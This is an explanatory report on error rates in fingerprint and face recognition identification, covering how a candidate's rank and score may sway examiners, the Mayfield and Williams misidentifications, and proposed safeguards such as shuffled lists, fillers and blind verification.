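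No two examiners made the same false identification, even though about 75 examiners judged each nonmated pair. But other examiners repeated 15% of the false exclusions. The prints in some mated pairs evidently look different to many people, while the false identifications seem more like individual lapses.

The rates also depend on how researchers treat inconclusive answers. If they count only identifications and exclusions, the false identification rate rises to about 0.3% and the false exclusion rate to 6.3%. Luby and Kadane (2025) address this problem for prints and bullets in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*.

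### Comparison with the 2011 study

The 2022 study repeated much of the design of *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011), which supplied the thresholds for Thompson's model. Ulery and colleagues drew their nonmated pairs from difficult comparisons produced by searches of the FBI's older, smaller database. Five of the 169 examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons, and no two examiners made the same error.

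Three of those five examiners were certified. For five of the six errors, a large majority of the other examiners had correctly excluded the pair. The examiners who erred rated the comparison as difficult in only two of the six cases, so an agency that gave extra checks only to comparisons its examiners found difficult would have missed the other four errors.

| | 2011 study | 2022 study |
|---|---|---|
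| People in the FBI database | 58 million | 128 million |
| Nonmated pairs in the pool | 224 | 151 |
| False identifications, usable latent prints | 0.15% | about 0.24% |
| False exclusions, usable latent prints | 7.5% | about 5.0% |

The 2022 figures in the last two rows leave out the "no value" responses to make them more comparable with the 2011 figures. Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that false identifications had become more common, and suggested that agencies' precautions for NGI searches may be working. But the comparison is too weak to rule out an increase, because the 2011 rate is based on only six errors and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.32%. And because nobody verified the answers, the precautions could have affected the results only through the examiners' own habits, such as a stricter threshold for database candidates.

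The 2011 rate is the share of nonmated pairs that examiners wrongly identified, although Zarwell and Dutton describe it as one error in every 1,000 identifications. The chance that an identification is wrong depends on the proportion of pairs that are mated. It was about 0.2% in 2011, when most pairs were mated, and about 1.3% in 2022, when most were nonmated.

### Pairs that mislead many examiners

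*Fingerprint Error Rate on Close Non-Matches (CNMs)* (Koehler and Liu, 2020) used a mandatory proficiency test at 125 Chinese fingerprint agencies. The test included two close non-matches, in which examiners could find eight minutiae that agreed before reaching one that did not. The agencies had five days to answer. The instructions discouraged answers of "inconclusive", in line with Chinese casework practice.

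False identifications made up 17 of 107 answers for one pair and 27 of 96 for the other. Even if all 125 agencies had answered and none of the missing ones had made the error, the rates would still be 13.6% and 21.6%. The written comments suggest that most examiners who erred had not noticed any important difference between the prints. A smaller group had noticed differences but often dismissed them as artifacts, such as marks left by the surface or processing.

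Other researchers had used one of these pairs before. *Coping with Close Non-Matches in Latent Print Comparison (re-)Training* (Eldridge, De Donno and colleagues, 2022) summarises the earlier results, including those from a 2012 test by Langenburg and colleagues with five close non-matches from an AFIS search.

| Test | Material | False identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Langenburg and colleagues, 158 experts | Five close non-matches | 2.2% |
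| Neumann and colleagues | One pair | 11 of 124 (8.9%) |
| Liu and colleagues | The same pair | 3 of 29 (10.3%) |
| Koehler and Liu | The same pair | 17 of 107 (15.9%) |
| Koehler and Liu | A new pair | 27 of 96 (28.1%) |

The three results for the same pair are close enough that chance could explain the differences. The pair misled examiners in more than one setting, so the high rate in China can't be due entirely to the examiners or the instructions there.

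### Why the rates differ so much

Hicklin and colleagues estimated an average error rate over 151 nonmated pairs, whereas Koehler and Liu measured the error rate on two hard nonmated pairs. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* compares proficiency tests to stress tests, which expose weaknesses that formal research may hide. Stress tests do not measure how often the stressful situation arises.

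The pool of pairs in the 2022 study probably contained none as misleading as Koehler and Liu's. The average error rate alone doesn't rule them out. If one wrong candidate in 100 misled 22% of examiners and the other 99 misled nobody, the average would be 0.22%, close to the FBI figure. But with 75 examiners per pair, a pair that misleading should have produced about 16 false identifications, and no pair in the study produced more than one.

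Such pairs could still turn up in casework. If the 151 pairs were a random sample of high-ranking wrong candidates, pairs of this kind could make up as much as about 2% of all such candidates even though none were found. The sample was not fully random, since all the latent prints came from 23 people, so this limit is only a rough guide.

Examiners also find it hard to predict which lookalikes will mislead their colleagues. Eldridge and colleagues built a library of about 5,500 latent prints from 100 donors and had police laboratories search for lookalikes in several AFIS databases. For each search, they kept the candidate at rank 1 and either the candidate at rank 2 or the closest lookalike the examiner could find further down. Ten specialists had chosen some of the searched areas, such as those with many ridge endings pointing the same way, because they expected close non-matches there.

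The team then picked 18 of the most convincing pairs, cropped the latent prints to remove obvious differences, and mixed them with mated pairs. For each pair, between 40 and 47 examiners had to choose "same source" or "different sources". They made very few false identifications, mostly on ordinary areas that the specialists had not chosen.

Eldridge and colleagues did not allow "inconclusive" answers, while the Chinese instructions only discouraged them, so this result makes it less likely that the instructions explain the high error rates in China. However, Eldridge's participants knew the study was about close non-matches and were probably on guard. The National Institute of Justice describes another test in which half of 200 pairs were close non-matches. The 56 experts who took it were right in 91% of 2,282 judgments, counting both kinds of error, and could generally tell when they were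 likely to be wrong.

### What the participants could see

According to the draft instructions for the 2022 study, participants would see one pair of prints at a time and be told which finger the exemplar came from, what surface the latent print was on and how it was developed. They had to submit each answer before seeing the next pair. The instructions do not mention a candidate list, a rank or a score. Ulery and colleagues also showed single pairs in a preassigned order.

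Casework gives examiners cues that participants in the black box study lacked, such as the score gap between the first and second candidates. *Next Generation Identification system* reports that, in the FBI Laboratory's own validation studies, this gap was the best indicator that the first candidate was the right one. An examiner who knows this has a reason to trust some top candidates more than others.

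The mix of pairs may also have made participants cautious. Only a fifth of the pairs were mated, and nobody told participants the proportion. Matches are much more common at rank 1 in a good AFIS, and Growns and colleagues found in their experiments that a high share of matches made people more willing to answer "match". The 0.2% may therefore be too low for examiners who have learned to expect a match at the top of the list. The call for participants also said that the exemplars came from NGI searches, which could have put examiners on guard against lookalikes.

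A black box study could measure the effect of rank directly by showing the same nonmated pair to some examiners as the first candidate and to others as the twelfth, then comparing the error rates. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 0.2% to 0.4%, the study would need roughly 12,000 judgments for each rank, or 24,000 in total, about twice the size of the 2022 study. Inconclusive answers are far more common than false identifications, so a smaller study could look for a shift from exclusion to inconclusive.

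### Blind tests at the Houston Forensic Science Center

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence for the city's police, tests its examiners with fake cases that look like real ones. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes the procedure for latent prints. Staff label volunteers' exemplars with invented names and add them to the regional AFIS, with permission from the county sheriff's office. The volunteers then handle everyday objects such as sunglasses or knives, which staff submit under real police case numbers.

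An examiner searches the AFIS, reviews the candidates and asks a second examiner to verify any possible match. By the end of 2018, examiners had completed 141 blind tests and recognised four as tests. They recognised one because, according to an examiner, nobody would hold a crowbar the way the prints suggested. The laboratory was still submitting blind latent print tests in 2025, according to the Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board Packet 01.9.26* (2026).

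*Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2021) analysed 376 prints from 144 of the fake cases. Examiners never linked a print to the wrong person. They reported no match for 41% of the prints even though the source was in the database, but the AFIS had left the source off the list for all except two of those prints. CSAFE reported that the source reached the top ten only 41.7% of the time in this study.

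The figures imply that about 126 lists contained the source, so examiners missed 2 of 126, or 1.6%. This does not contradict Dror and colleagues' finding that examiners miss more matches when the match is low on the list. The source, when listed, is usually at or near the top, so few of the 126 lists can have had it lower down.

About 220 other searches returned only wrong candidates. Examiners rejected all of them, even though reporting a possible match requires less certainty than an identification. Unlike the black box studies, these tests used the laboratory's ordinary candidate lists, with the order and any scores that examiners normally see. But with no errors in about 220 lists, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.4% per source-absent list. The results also probably omit any errors that the second examiner caught.

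Houston's examiners may also have had little reason to trust the top candidate. In the laboratory's real casework in 2018, only 20.7% of 11,812 AFIS entries led to a possible match, according to CSAFE's *Latent Print Comparison and Examiner Conclusions* (2020). The share ranged from 13.3% to 27.1% across examiners. Rank may have more influence at an agency whose AFIS searches lead to possible matches more often.

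### How much rank could add after verification

These results suggest that the earlier illustration of Thompson's model overestimated false identifications at rank 1. It assumed that wrong candidates at this rank look one standard deviation more similar than ordinary nonmated pairs, which gave 244 false identifications per 10,000. Examiners in the 2022 study made about 20 per 10,000 nonmated pairs from searches, although some of those pairs may not have been at rank 1.

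Suppose that ranking a candidate first doubles this rate. In 10,000 source-absent searches, the first examiner would then wrongly identify 40 top candidates instead of 20. Even a small effect on examiners' decisions could cause this. Examiners in the study called 12.9% of nonmated pairs inconclusive, and the rate would double if rank changed about one in 65 of those decisions to an identification.

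A second examiner who judged the pair independently would catch nearly all of these errors. In the 2022 study, about 74 other examiners saw each pair that an examiner had misjudged, and none of them repeated the mistake in well over 1,000 judgments. For ordinary wrong candidates, doubling the first examiner's error rate would therefore add almost nothing to the errors that independent verification misses.

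Close non-matches are harder to catch because they mislead both examiners more often. If each examiner has a 22% chance of making a false identification, both will make it about 5% of the time. If one top candidate in 1,000 is this misleading, about 0.5 false identifications would go undetected in 10,000 source-absent searches. If the share is 2%, the rough upper limit, about 10 would. If rank raised each examiner's chance of error from 22% to 30%, these figures would rise to about 0.9 and 18.

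The increase is this large only if both examiners know the candidate's rank. If only the first knows it, the figures rise by about a third. Verification also catches far fewer errors when the second examiner already knows the first one's conclusion. If second examiners always agreed with the first, all 40 errors in the first example would remain, instead of almost none. Gardner, Kelley and Pan (2019), in *Latent Print Proficiency Testing*, found that verification did little to reduce errors in tests that examiners knew were tests. If an agency's verifiers work that way, most of any rank effect could remain in its reported identifications. Houston's 220 lists are too few to show whether this happens there.

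## Case records: where misidentified people stood on the list

Brandon Mayfield was fourth on a list of fingerprint candidates when an FBI examiner wrongly identified him in 2004. Robert Williams was ninth on the list of faces that led Detroit police to arrest him in 2020. Neither man was first, so a habit of accepting the first candidate cannot explain either error. A weaker effect of position could still have contributed to both, but the surviving records are not detailed enough to show whether it did.

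### Mayfield: fourth of 20

After the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, Spanish police sent the FBI images of latent prints, including one from a bag of detonators. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*, FBI examiner Terry Green searched for that print in three files, and the software returned up to 20 scored candidates from each. Green found no match among the candidates from the civil file or the file of suspected terrorists. He identified Mayfield, who had the fourth-highest score of the 20 candidates from the criminal file. The lists showed no names, so Green did not know who the candidate was.

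If Green worked from the top, he had already passed over three candidates that the software rated as more similar, as well as the top candidates on the other two lists, which makes blind trust in rank 1 unlikely. But fourth of 20 is still near the top, and Green might have judged the same print more strictly at position 18. An examiner whose false identifications were spread evenly across the list would make one in five of them in the first four places, so Mayfield's position is not evidence that Green favored the top. The Inspector General's account of the identification gives Mayfield's rank but not his score, so it is unclear whether his score was close to the leading candidate's or far below it.

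Green told the Inspector General that he stopped comparing candidates once he had identified Mayfield, which was standard practice in his unit. Stopping cannot have caused the error, because he had already made it, but it may have kept him from noticing it. If another candidate's print had agreed with the latent print almost as well as Mayfield's did, Green might have realised that this much agreement could arise by chance. The FBI withdrew the identification only after it examined the prints of another man, Ouhnane Daoud, according to a later review by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. By then, Mayfield had spent 14 days in custody.

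### Williams: ninth of 243

In March 2019, the Michigan State Police used a still from a Detroit shop's security video to search for a man who had stolen watches there. Jennifer Coulson, the examiner who ran the search, had taken one-time courses in face comparison from the FBI and a private company. Her account is in *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2023).

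The search used three algorithms. ROC's (also called Rank One) and NEC's each returned 243 faces from the state's own database, and the FBI's returned nothing. A driver's licence photograph of Williams was ninth on ROC's list, but he was not on NEC's list.

Coulson's manager, Krystal Howard, testified that the faces appeared in order of similarity, each with a score out of 1,000 underneath (*Videotaped deposition of Krystal Howard*, U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2023). Examiners learned in training not to look at the scores, and Coulson testified that she didn't, although she could see them and knew what the order meant. Her testimony is weak evidence that the scores had no influence, since people have little insight into what sways their judgment. Howard had looked up the search before testifying, but she gave Williams's position and not his score.

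Position clearly affected which faces Coulson looked at. She usually compared about the first 25 faces when the probe image was good, and up to about 150 when it was poor. That would leave about 93 to 218 of the 243 faces unexamined, and she would probably not have seen Williams at position 200. Position can have this effect even if it doesn't bias how an examiner judges a face. Coulson could not recall how many faces she compared in this case, or whether she continued past Williams. Howard said examiners may stop when they reach a face they think is right.

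The two women also described the review differently. Coulson said she compared each face feature by feature until she stopped going through the list, while Howard said examiners did this only for faces that already looked similar. If Howard is right, examiners reject most candidates on a quick first impression. Rank or score could affect that impression, and the written comparison would not show it.

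Some of the software's output should have counted against identifying Williams. Clare Garvie, a researcher who advises defence lawyers on face recognition, argues that a search can cast doubt on an identification if it fails to return a defendant whose photograph is in the database. NEC's algorithm searched the same photographs as ROC's and did not list Williams. Coulson knew this but did not use it, and no protocol required her to. Howard also believed that the database held other photographs of Williams that ROC had not returned.

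NEC's omission of Williams was not strong evidence against a match, since Howard called the algorithm antiquated and thought the state might not have updated it since 2001. His ninth place wasn't either, given the poor image. Even so, Coulson might have been more cautious if she had given the algorithms' results more weight. Automation bias would have pushed her towards the eight faces ranked above Williams.

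A second reviewer agreed with Coulson's choice. Howard testified that this reviewer received only the lead report, which showed the probe image and Williams's photograph. Howard did not believe she had been given the full lists. If so, she accepted the match without seeing a rank or score. She knew that a colleague had selected Williams, which may have influenced her as much as the resemblance did.

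The detectives' records were even vaguer. A police report quoted in PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws* says only that "Facial Recognition came back with a hit", without mentioning that the software had rated eight other faces as more similar. The state's lead report did warn that the result was not probable cause for an arrest. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, detectives then showed a photo lineup to a security contractor who had seen only the video, and used the contractor's identification to obtain a warrant.

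### Other cases

Detroit police arrested Michael Oliver in July 2019 over a phone snatching, after a detective used face recognition on a distorted still from a video of the incident (*Oliver v. City of Detroit*, Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse). In August 2023, the ACLU of Michigan learned that the same force had arrested a woman who was eight months pregnant for a carjacking she did not commit. *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong* (Fitzgerald, 2026) describes a case reported in February 2026 in which a search wrongly matched a probe image to Beau Burgess and an eyewitness then picked him from a set of photographs.

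These accounts show that face searches have led police to the wrong people. They are evidence for or against an effect of rank only if they also include each person's place on the list and some idea of how the reviewer treated the other candidates.

Reviewers sometimes choose people from far down the list, at least at agencies whose lists run to hundreds of faces. An affidavit published by NACDL, the US association of criminal defence lawyers, cites police documents in which a person whom police later charged had appeared at rank 319. The affidavit does not say that this person was innocent.

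### Evidence from examiners' working habits

Studies of routine casework do not rely only on errors that became public. For a doctoral thesis, *An Industrial Revolution for Fingerprint Science*, Charlton (2011) reviewed live casework and interviewed fingerprint examiners. The casework data cover how 13 examiners' AFIS searches varied with the pattern of the latent print, and how searching differed between major and routine crimes. Examiners choose which prints to search before they have a candidate list, so these choices cannot show whether a candidate's position on the list affects decisions. But the choices affect which prints produce lists, and an agency that searches only its clearest prints should see fewer true sources at low ranks.

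Charlton also argues that examiners' motives affect their decision thresholds. *Fact or friction* (Stevenage and Pitfield, 2016) summarises interviews in which examiners told Charlton and colleagues that they feared making errors and felt great satisfaction at finding a match in a serious or long-running case. A wish to find a match could make an examiner more lenient with every candidate. If the examiner also works from the top of the list and stops at the first acceptable print, more of the errors will fall near the top, even if the examiner gives rank no weight.

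However, stopping early would not concentrate the errors much near the top of the list. If each wrong candidate has a 1% chance of being accepted, there would be only about 17% fewer false identifications at position 20 than at position 1. The chance of acceptance would have to be far higher for stopping alone to produce a steep decline.

Experience with the task may matter too. Fitzgerald cites results from Heyer and colleagues in which professional face reviewers with the lightest daily workload had an error rate of 24%, compared with 10% for those with the heaviest. Practice may have made the busier reviewers better, or agencies may give more work to people who are already good at it. Either way, comparing errors across ranks could mislead if some reviewers handle the short, easy lists and others the long, difficult ones.

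### Why known errors are a poor sample

Police and courts discover only some misidentifications, and the chance of discovering one may depend on the person's rank. Fitzgerald points out that a face search selects people who look like the culprit, which makes an eyewitness more likely to pick an innocent suspect from a lineup. The closest lookalikes tend to be at the top of the list. Innocent people ranked there may be the hardest to clear, because witnesses, detectives and jurors will see the resemblance too.

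Suppose reviewers wrongly select 100 people from rank 1 and another 100 from lower ranks. If 5% of the first group and 15% of the second are later cleared, 5 errors at rank 1 and 15 at lower ranks will become public. Someone counting those cases would conclude that lower-ranked people are misidentified three times as often, although the two groups were the same size. The opposite bias could also occur, for instance if defence lawyers investigate strong "hits" more thoroughly than weak ones.

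A witness is less likely to support a fingerprint error in this way, because two people with similar fingerprints need not have similar faces. But a fingerprint match may also face fewer challenges, because few suspects have a second police force working on the same print, as Mayfield did. Stevenage and Pitfield note that his case came to light because the Spanish police doubted the FBI's conclusion and kept looking.

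Case records contain even less evidence of missed matches, the errors most clearly linked to low positions on the candidate list. When a Michigan examiner finds no suitable candidate, the unit tells the police and the request ends.

As in the fingerprint experiment, similarity alone could explain errors near the top of the list. We can't know what Coulson would have decided if Williams had been first, or if she had not seen the ranking. Estimating the effect of rank requires examiners' decisions on many candidates, including the wrong ones they correctly rejected.

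### What agencies would need to record

The Williams case is unusually well documented because he sued, but his position on the candidate list came out only in testimony almost four years after the search. The table compares what a useful log would contain with what the two depositions revealed.

| Log entry | What it would help to establish | Williams search |
|---|---|---|
| Original rank and displayed position of every candidate | Whether examiners treat similar candidates differently by position | Williams ninth on one list, absent from the other |
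| Score of every candidate, and whether it was visible | Whether decisions follow the scores | Scores visible, but Howard did not give his |
| Order of viewing and time spent on each candidate | Who was never examined, and where the examiner stopped | Coulson could not recall |
| Decision on every candidate, with the time it was made | How often examiners reject or hesitate over wrong candidates | Written comparison for the chosen lead only |
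| Algorithm version | Whether ranks and scores are comparable across searches | Vendor gave two version numbers for ROC |
| Later evidence about the true source | Which decisions were wrong | Unit probably began routine follow-up only after 2019 |

The last entry is the hardest to obtain. Howard said her unit now asks police a month or two later whether a lead was successful, but often gets no reply. Even a "yes" may mean only that police made an arrest, as they did in Williams's case. Researchers would need confirmation that does not depend on the face match, such as DNA or reliable evidence of where the person was.

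Current disclosure rules do not fill these gaps. The settlement of Williams's lawsuit requires Detroit police to disclose the probe image, any edits to it, and the dates of the candidate's photographs in the database, but not rank, score or list length (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice*, 2024). Fitzgerald's checklist for assessing face recognition cases has 11 questions, none about where the suspect stood on the list.

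The settlement also requires an audit of past Detroit cases in which a face recognition lead preceded an arrest or a warrant. Auditors must check whether independent evidence supported the arrest or warrant. The audit could uncover more wrongful arrests, but it cannot yield an error rate for each rank because it excludes searches that produced no lead and leads that police did not pursue.

With complete logs, an agency could ask a separate panel to rate the similarity of each logged pair without seeing its rank or score. Researchers could then compare the examiners' original decisions on pairs that the panel rated equally similar but that had appeared at different positions. If examiners had chosen wrong candidates more often when they appeared near the top, position would be a likely cause. Some of the difference could still come from similarity that the panel missed. Randomizing the displayed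 positions would remove that doubt, provided the log also kept the original rank.

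## Proposals and practice: hiding scores, shuffling candidates and other safeguards

The UK's forensic regulator suggested in 2020 that agencies could shuffle AFIS candidate lists, and in 2023 the Dutch national police were considering it. Yet nobody appears to have published a test of how working examiners perform with and without either the ranked order or the scores. Shuffling could also lead examiners to miss more matches. A good AFIS puts nearly every match at rank 1, and shuffling would move most of them to lower positions, where examiners in the field experiment missed more.

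| Proposal | What it should prevent | Tested with working examiners? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the scores | A high score making a wrong candidate look better | Apparently not |
| Shuffle the list | Expecting the match at the top and neglecting the rest | Apparently not, though one field experiment moved the matches |
| Reveal rank and score only after a decision | Hidden influence on the decision | Apparently not with candidate lists |
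| Shorten the list | Fatigue and extra chances of error | Yes, with face reviewers |
| Add known non-matches | Expecting a match, and errors that nobody notices | Yes, with 43 fingerprint examiners |
| Show candidates one at a time | Picking the best of a bad set | Apparently not with candidate lists |
| Give the second examiner no rank or score | Both examiners making the same error | Only indirectly, through repeat judgments in accuracy studies |

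### The Dutch workflow

Gibb and Riemen describe how the Dutch national police divide a fingerprint search among several people. Only the examiner who first assesses the latent print knows the circumstances of the case. The examiner who launches the search does not review the results. A second examiner decides whether the candidate list contains a hit. If it does, two more examiners each make a full comparison without seeing the other's work.

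Those two examiners must finish and lock their analysis of the latent print before the system displays the exemplar. They mark each feature green, yellow or red according to how confident they are in it. They mark in blue any feature they notice only after seeing the exemplar, so a colleague or a court can see how much of the agreement came from working backwards from the exemplar. If the two disagree, the police can bring in three further examiners, who compare the prints separately and then discuss them. If they still cannot agree, the most cautious conclusion stands.

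A second examiner also repeats searches that produce no hit, after encoding the print again. A third may do the same, depending on the print's potential value as evidence. Ordinary verification rarely catches missed matches, but a fresh reviewer should find many of them, since other examiners in the FBI's 2022 study repeated only 15% of false exclusions.

The Dutch candidate list leaves out names but still includes the score. Gibb and Riemen write that the police are considering removing the score and shuffling the candidates, and that the police need more research on how this would affect examiners' results and work. There appears to be no public record that the police have since adopted either change. Riemen manages the system, and the paper gives no error rates from before and after the safeguards. The paper is good evidence that a national police force can run such a workflow, but it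 doesn't show how many errors the workflow prevents.

Even when tasks are separated, the last two examiners can expect a match without knowing anything about rank or score. They open a single exemplar instead of the ranked list, but they receive a print only after a colleague has called a hit.

### Recommendations for face searches

Stewart and Kukucka cite the Dutch idea as a model for face searches. They think the most cautious system would hide biographical details and scores and put the faces in random order. Alternatively, they suggest hiding the scores until the reviewer records a decision. The reviewer could then change the decision, provided the system logged the change. They also want a qualified colleague to check each decision without knowing what it was.

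Their other recommendations, drawn from research on eyewitnesses, are to remind reviewers that the culprit may not be on the list and to show them the faces one at a time. When people see several faces together, they tend to choose whichever looks most like the culprit, even if none is a good match. Seeing one face at a time encourages them to ask whether that face matches. The benefit may be smaller for reviewers, who do not have to rely on memory.

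Showing candidates one at a time does not hide their rank if the highest-scoring candidate always comes first. It could strengthen the effect of position, because a reviewer would reach the lowest candidates only after rejecting all the others. Fingerprint examiners already compare candidates one by one, and position still affected their decisions in the field experiment.

### Removing the scores

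An agency can remove scores just by changing the display. Examiners would then be unable to use a high score as a reason to look for agreement, or a low one as a reason to reject a candidate quickly. Michigan uses a weaker safeguard, in which the scores stay on the screen but face examiners are trained not to look at them.

Removing scores would affect some examiners more than others, because examiners use them in very different ways. NIST's 2012 human factors report found that some applied a cut-off, and others compared a candidate only if its score was well above the next one. Some gave weight to a high score or rank, and some ignored both. Removing scores would make practice more uniform, but examiners who use them to skip weak candidates would have more comparisons to do.

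There is little evidence that scores cause false identifications, and the experiments with single face pairs suggest that removing scores while keeping the order could give rank more influence. Shuffling the list while leaving the scores visible does not hide the ranking, because examiners can work it out from the scores.

### What shuffling costs

Suppose a system returns a list of 15 candidates. When the list includes the true source, the source is ranked first 95% of the time and is otherwise equally likely to be at any rank from 2 to 15. An examiner who works from the top and stops on finding the source makes an average of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 8.5, or about 1.4, comparisons. If the list is shuffled, the average is 8, because the source is equally likely to be at any position. A search that doesn't find the source takes 15 comparisons in either case.

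The total burden therefore depends on how often searches produce a possible match. In Houston in 2018, about 20.7% of AFIS entries did.

| Hits per 1,000 searches | Comparisons, ranked lists | Comparisons, shuffled lists | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 | about 12,200 | about 13,600 | 11% |
| 500 | about 8,200 | 11,500 | 40% |
| 800 | 4,100 | 9,400 | 129% |

Shuffling would add little work at an agency like Houston's, but it would more than double the number of comparisons at an agency that finds a match in most searches. The time spent would rise proportionally less, because examiners reject many candidates quickly. For example, if an easy rejection takes one minute and a full comparison with the true source takes 30, shuffling lengthens the average successful search from about 30 minutes to 37.

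A more serious objection to shuffling than lost time is that it could make examiners miss more matches. Suppose examiners miss an extra 2% of the matches in positions 6 to 15 because of where they appear. In 1,000 ranked lists that contain the source, about 36 matches are in those positions, so examiners would miss fewer than one extra match. In 1,000 shuffled lists, about 667 would be in those positions, and examiners would miss about 13 extra matches.

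Whether this would happen depends on why examiners miss matches low on the list. Fatigue would also affect examiners working through a shuffled list, but if they have learned to expect a match at the top, that expectation should fade once they know the order is random. The field experiment cannot settle this, because its examiners thought the lists were normal casework.

An agency with a very accurate system has little to gain from shuffling, which would prevent less than one miss in those 1,000 lists even in the best case. With an older system that ranked only 60% of its listed sources first, about 286 of 1,000 matches would be in positions 6 to 15, and shuffling could prevent up to six misses.

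The stronger argument for shuffling is that it could reduce false identifications. If examiners are more lenient with the first candidate, shuffling would stop the closest lookalike from always benefiting from that leniency. In the earlier example where being ranked first doubled the error rate, shuffling would prevent about 20 false identifications in 10,000 source-absent searches. Independent verification would catch nearly all of those anyway, so shuffling would help more at agencies where the second examiner knows the first one's conclusion.

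When the source is on the list, though, shuffling could increase false identifications. In the example, an examiner sees on average about 0.4 wrong candidates before reaching the source on the ranked list, compared with 7 on the shuffled list. Many of these will be poor matches, but the examiner could mistakenly identify any of them and stop before reaching the source.

An agency could avoid this by requiring examiners to compare every candidate on the list before they record an identification. Every search would then take 15 comparisons, about 23% more than ranked lists take at Houston's hit rate. An examiner who had wrongly settled on one candidate would still see the true source if it was on the list. The rule would also help with ranked lists, so an agency could adopt it without shuffling the candidates.

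### Deciding first and seeing the score later

Examiners who never see rank or score lose information that could correct their mistakes. FBI validation studies show how informative a score can be. Tom, Knorr and Davis report in *Next Generation Identification system* that the first candidate was the source in 99.3% of trials where it scored at least 1,200 points above the second.

If the same percentage held in casework, 1,000 searches with a gap that large would produce 993 top candidates who were the source and 7 who were not. At the exclusion rates in the FBI's 2022 study, examiners would exclude about 42 of the true sources and 5 of the wrong candidates, so about nine in ten of their exclusions would be mistakes. The real proportion is probably lower, because prints that produce a large gap tend to be clear and examiners should wrongly exclude fewer of them. Even with a false exclusion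 rate of 1%, about two-thirds of the exclusions would be wrong.

A system that revealed the scores after the decision could flag these cases. It should not reveal them earlier, because an examiner who accepted every top candidate with a large gap would make seven false identifications in the same 1,000 searches. A false identification is much harder to undo than a missed match that a colleague can look at again.

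If the original examiner takes the second look, sees the score and changes an exclusion to an identification, the log will show that the score prompted the change. But recording the influence does not remove it, as Stewart and Kukucka acknowledge. The agency could instead send the pair to another examiner, without explaining why, among other pairs chosen at random for checking, so that the new conclusion would rest on the prints alone.

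The agency would also have to decide whether to reveal the raw score or something easier to interpret. A paper from the Fingerprint Quality Standards Specialist Group (FQSSG), which advises the UK regulator, describes a University of Lausanne model called XENA that turns AFIS scores into likelihood ratios, much like the Dutch method that Ramos and colleagues tested. XENA simulates distorted impressions of the candidate's finger to estimate what scores a true source would produce. If the examiner decides first, the laboratory can report the likelihood ratio separately, which avoids counting the same minutiae twice.

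Delayed disclosure still has the drawbacks of shuffling. Hiding rank during the first review requires showing the candidates in some other order, so examiners have to make extra comparisons and risk fatigue.

### Shorter lists

A shorter candidate list makes fatigue less likely, and the experiments with face reviewers suggest that it also makes false identifications less likely. Tom and colleagues report that the FBI Laboratory's examiners now compare fewer candidates per search because the software has become more accurate. Many other examiners already stop at rank 5 or 10, according to the 2012 human factors report, and some agencies make this their policy.

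Cutting the list in the example from 15 candidates to 5 would lose about 3.6% of the sources, or 7 of Houston's 207, but it would make shuffling practical. A shuffled list of five takes 3 comparisons on average when there is a hit and 5 when there isn't. That is about 4,600 comparisons per 1,000 searches, less than half the work of reviewing 15 candidates in ranked order. For serious crimes, the agency could send the remaining ten candidates to another examiner.

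The software could also use the scores to set the length of the candidate list. Dvornychenko and Quinn's *Exploring the Methodology and Utility of Standardized Latent Fingerprint Matcher Scoring* examines six ways to put AFIS scores on a common scale, partly so that agencies can shorten their lists. A system using such a scale might return one candidate when the top score is far ahead and 15 when the scores are close together. But the examiner would soon learn that a list of one means the top candidate scored far above the rest, so the length would act as a score even if every number were hidden.

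### Adding people who cannot be the source

An agency could keep every list the same length by adding known non-matches, often called fillers. These are prints or faces of people who could not have left the trace, such as people who died before the crime. The examiner does not know which candidates are fillers. If the examiner identifies one, the agency knows the decision is wrong, which it cannot tell as easily when the examiner wrongly identifies an ordinary candidate.

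Fillers also let an agency estimate errors it cannot detect directly. Suppose a third of the candidates are fillers and they resemble the trace as closely as the other wrong candidates do. About a third of false identifications should then be of fillers. If examiners identify four fillers in a year, they have probably also wrongly identified about eight innocent people from the database.

That estimate fails if the fillers are easy to reject. A search of ten million people will usually find closer lookalikes than a search of 100,000 dead people. An examiner could correctly reject every filler and still accept an innocent candidate who looks much more like the source. Mayfield's print might well have stood out from the fillers.

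*The impact of evidence lineups on fingerprint expert decisions* (Kukucka, Dror and colleagues, 2020) tested the method with 43 experienced fingerprint examiners. Some comparisons followed standard practice, with one suspect's print beside the latent print, and others used an array of prints. With arrays, examiners made fewer correct identifications and more often answered "inconclusive". Because errors were rare, the study provides better evidence of the drawbacks of fillers than of how many innocent people they protect.

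The results may not carry over to candidate lists, because an AFIS examiner already sees many wrong candidates. Fillers would make more difference at the verification stage, where the second examiner often receives a single print. *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* reports two experiments that support using them there. In the first, a repeat of an earlier study of novices, fillers reduced the effect of suggestive case information. In the second, using fillers only for verification also reduced incorrect matches.

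This would require far fewer extra comparisons than adding fillers to every search. With 207 hits per 1,000 searches, five fillers per verification would add about 1,000 comparisons. Adding five to every candidate list would add about 4,000 in the searches without a hit alone. Researchers are also extending the method. *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (2025) is an experiment with mock fingerprint examiners, and *Face Matching Lineups* (Yuen, 2024) applies the method to identification from video.

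### What the second examiner knows

Hiding rank and score from the second examiner is probably the easiest safeguard to adopt because it doesn't change the first review. It requires no extra comparisons if the agency already verifies its hits, and it makes rank or score less likely to lead both examiners into the same error.

The FBI introduced blind verification after the Mayfield case. According to the UK Forensic Science Regulator's *Cognitive Bias Effects Relevant to Forensic Science Examinations* (2020), the second examiner must not know the first examiner's conclusion or the background of the case, and the two must not have discussed the print. The FBI requires blind verification when a case rests on a conclusion about a single print, or when examiners disagree. Scotland's fingerprint service applies it to the lead identification in a case.

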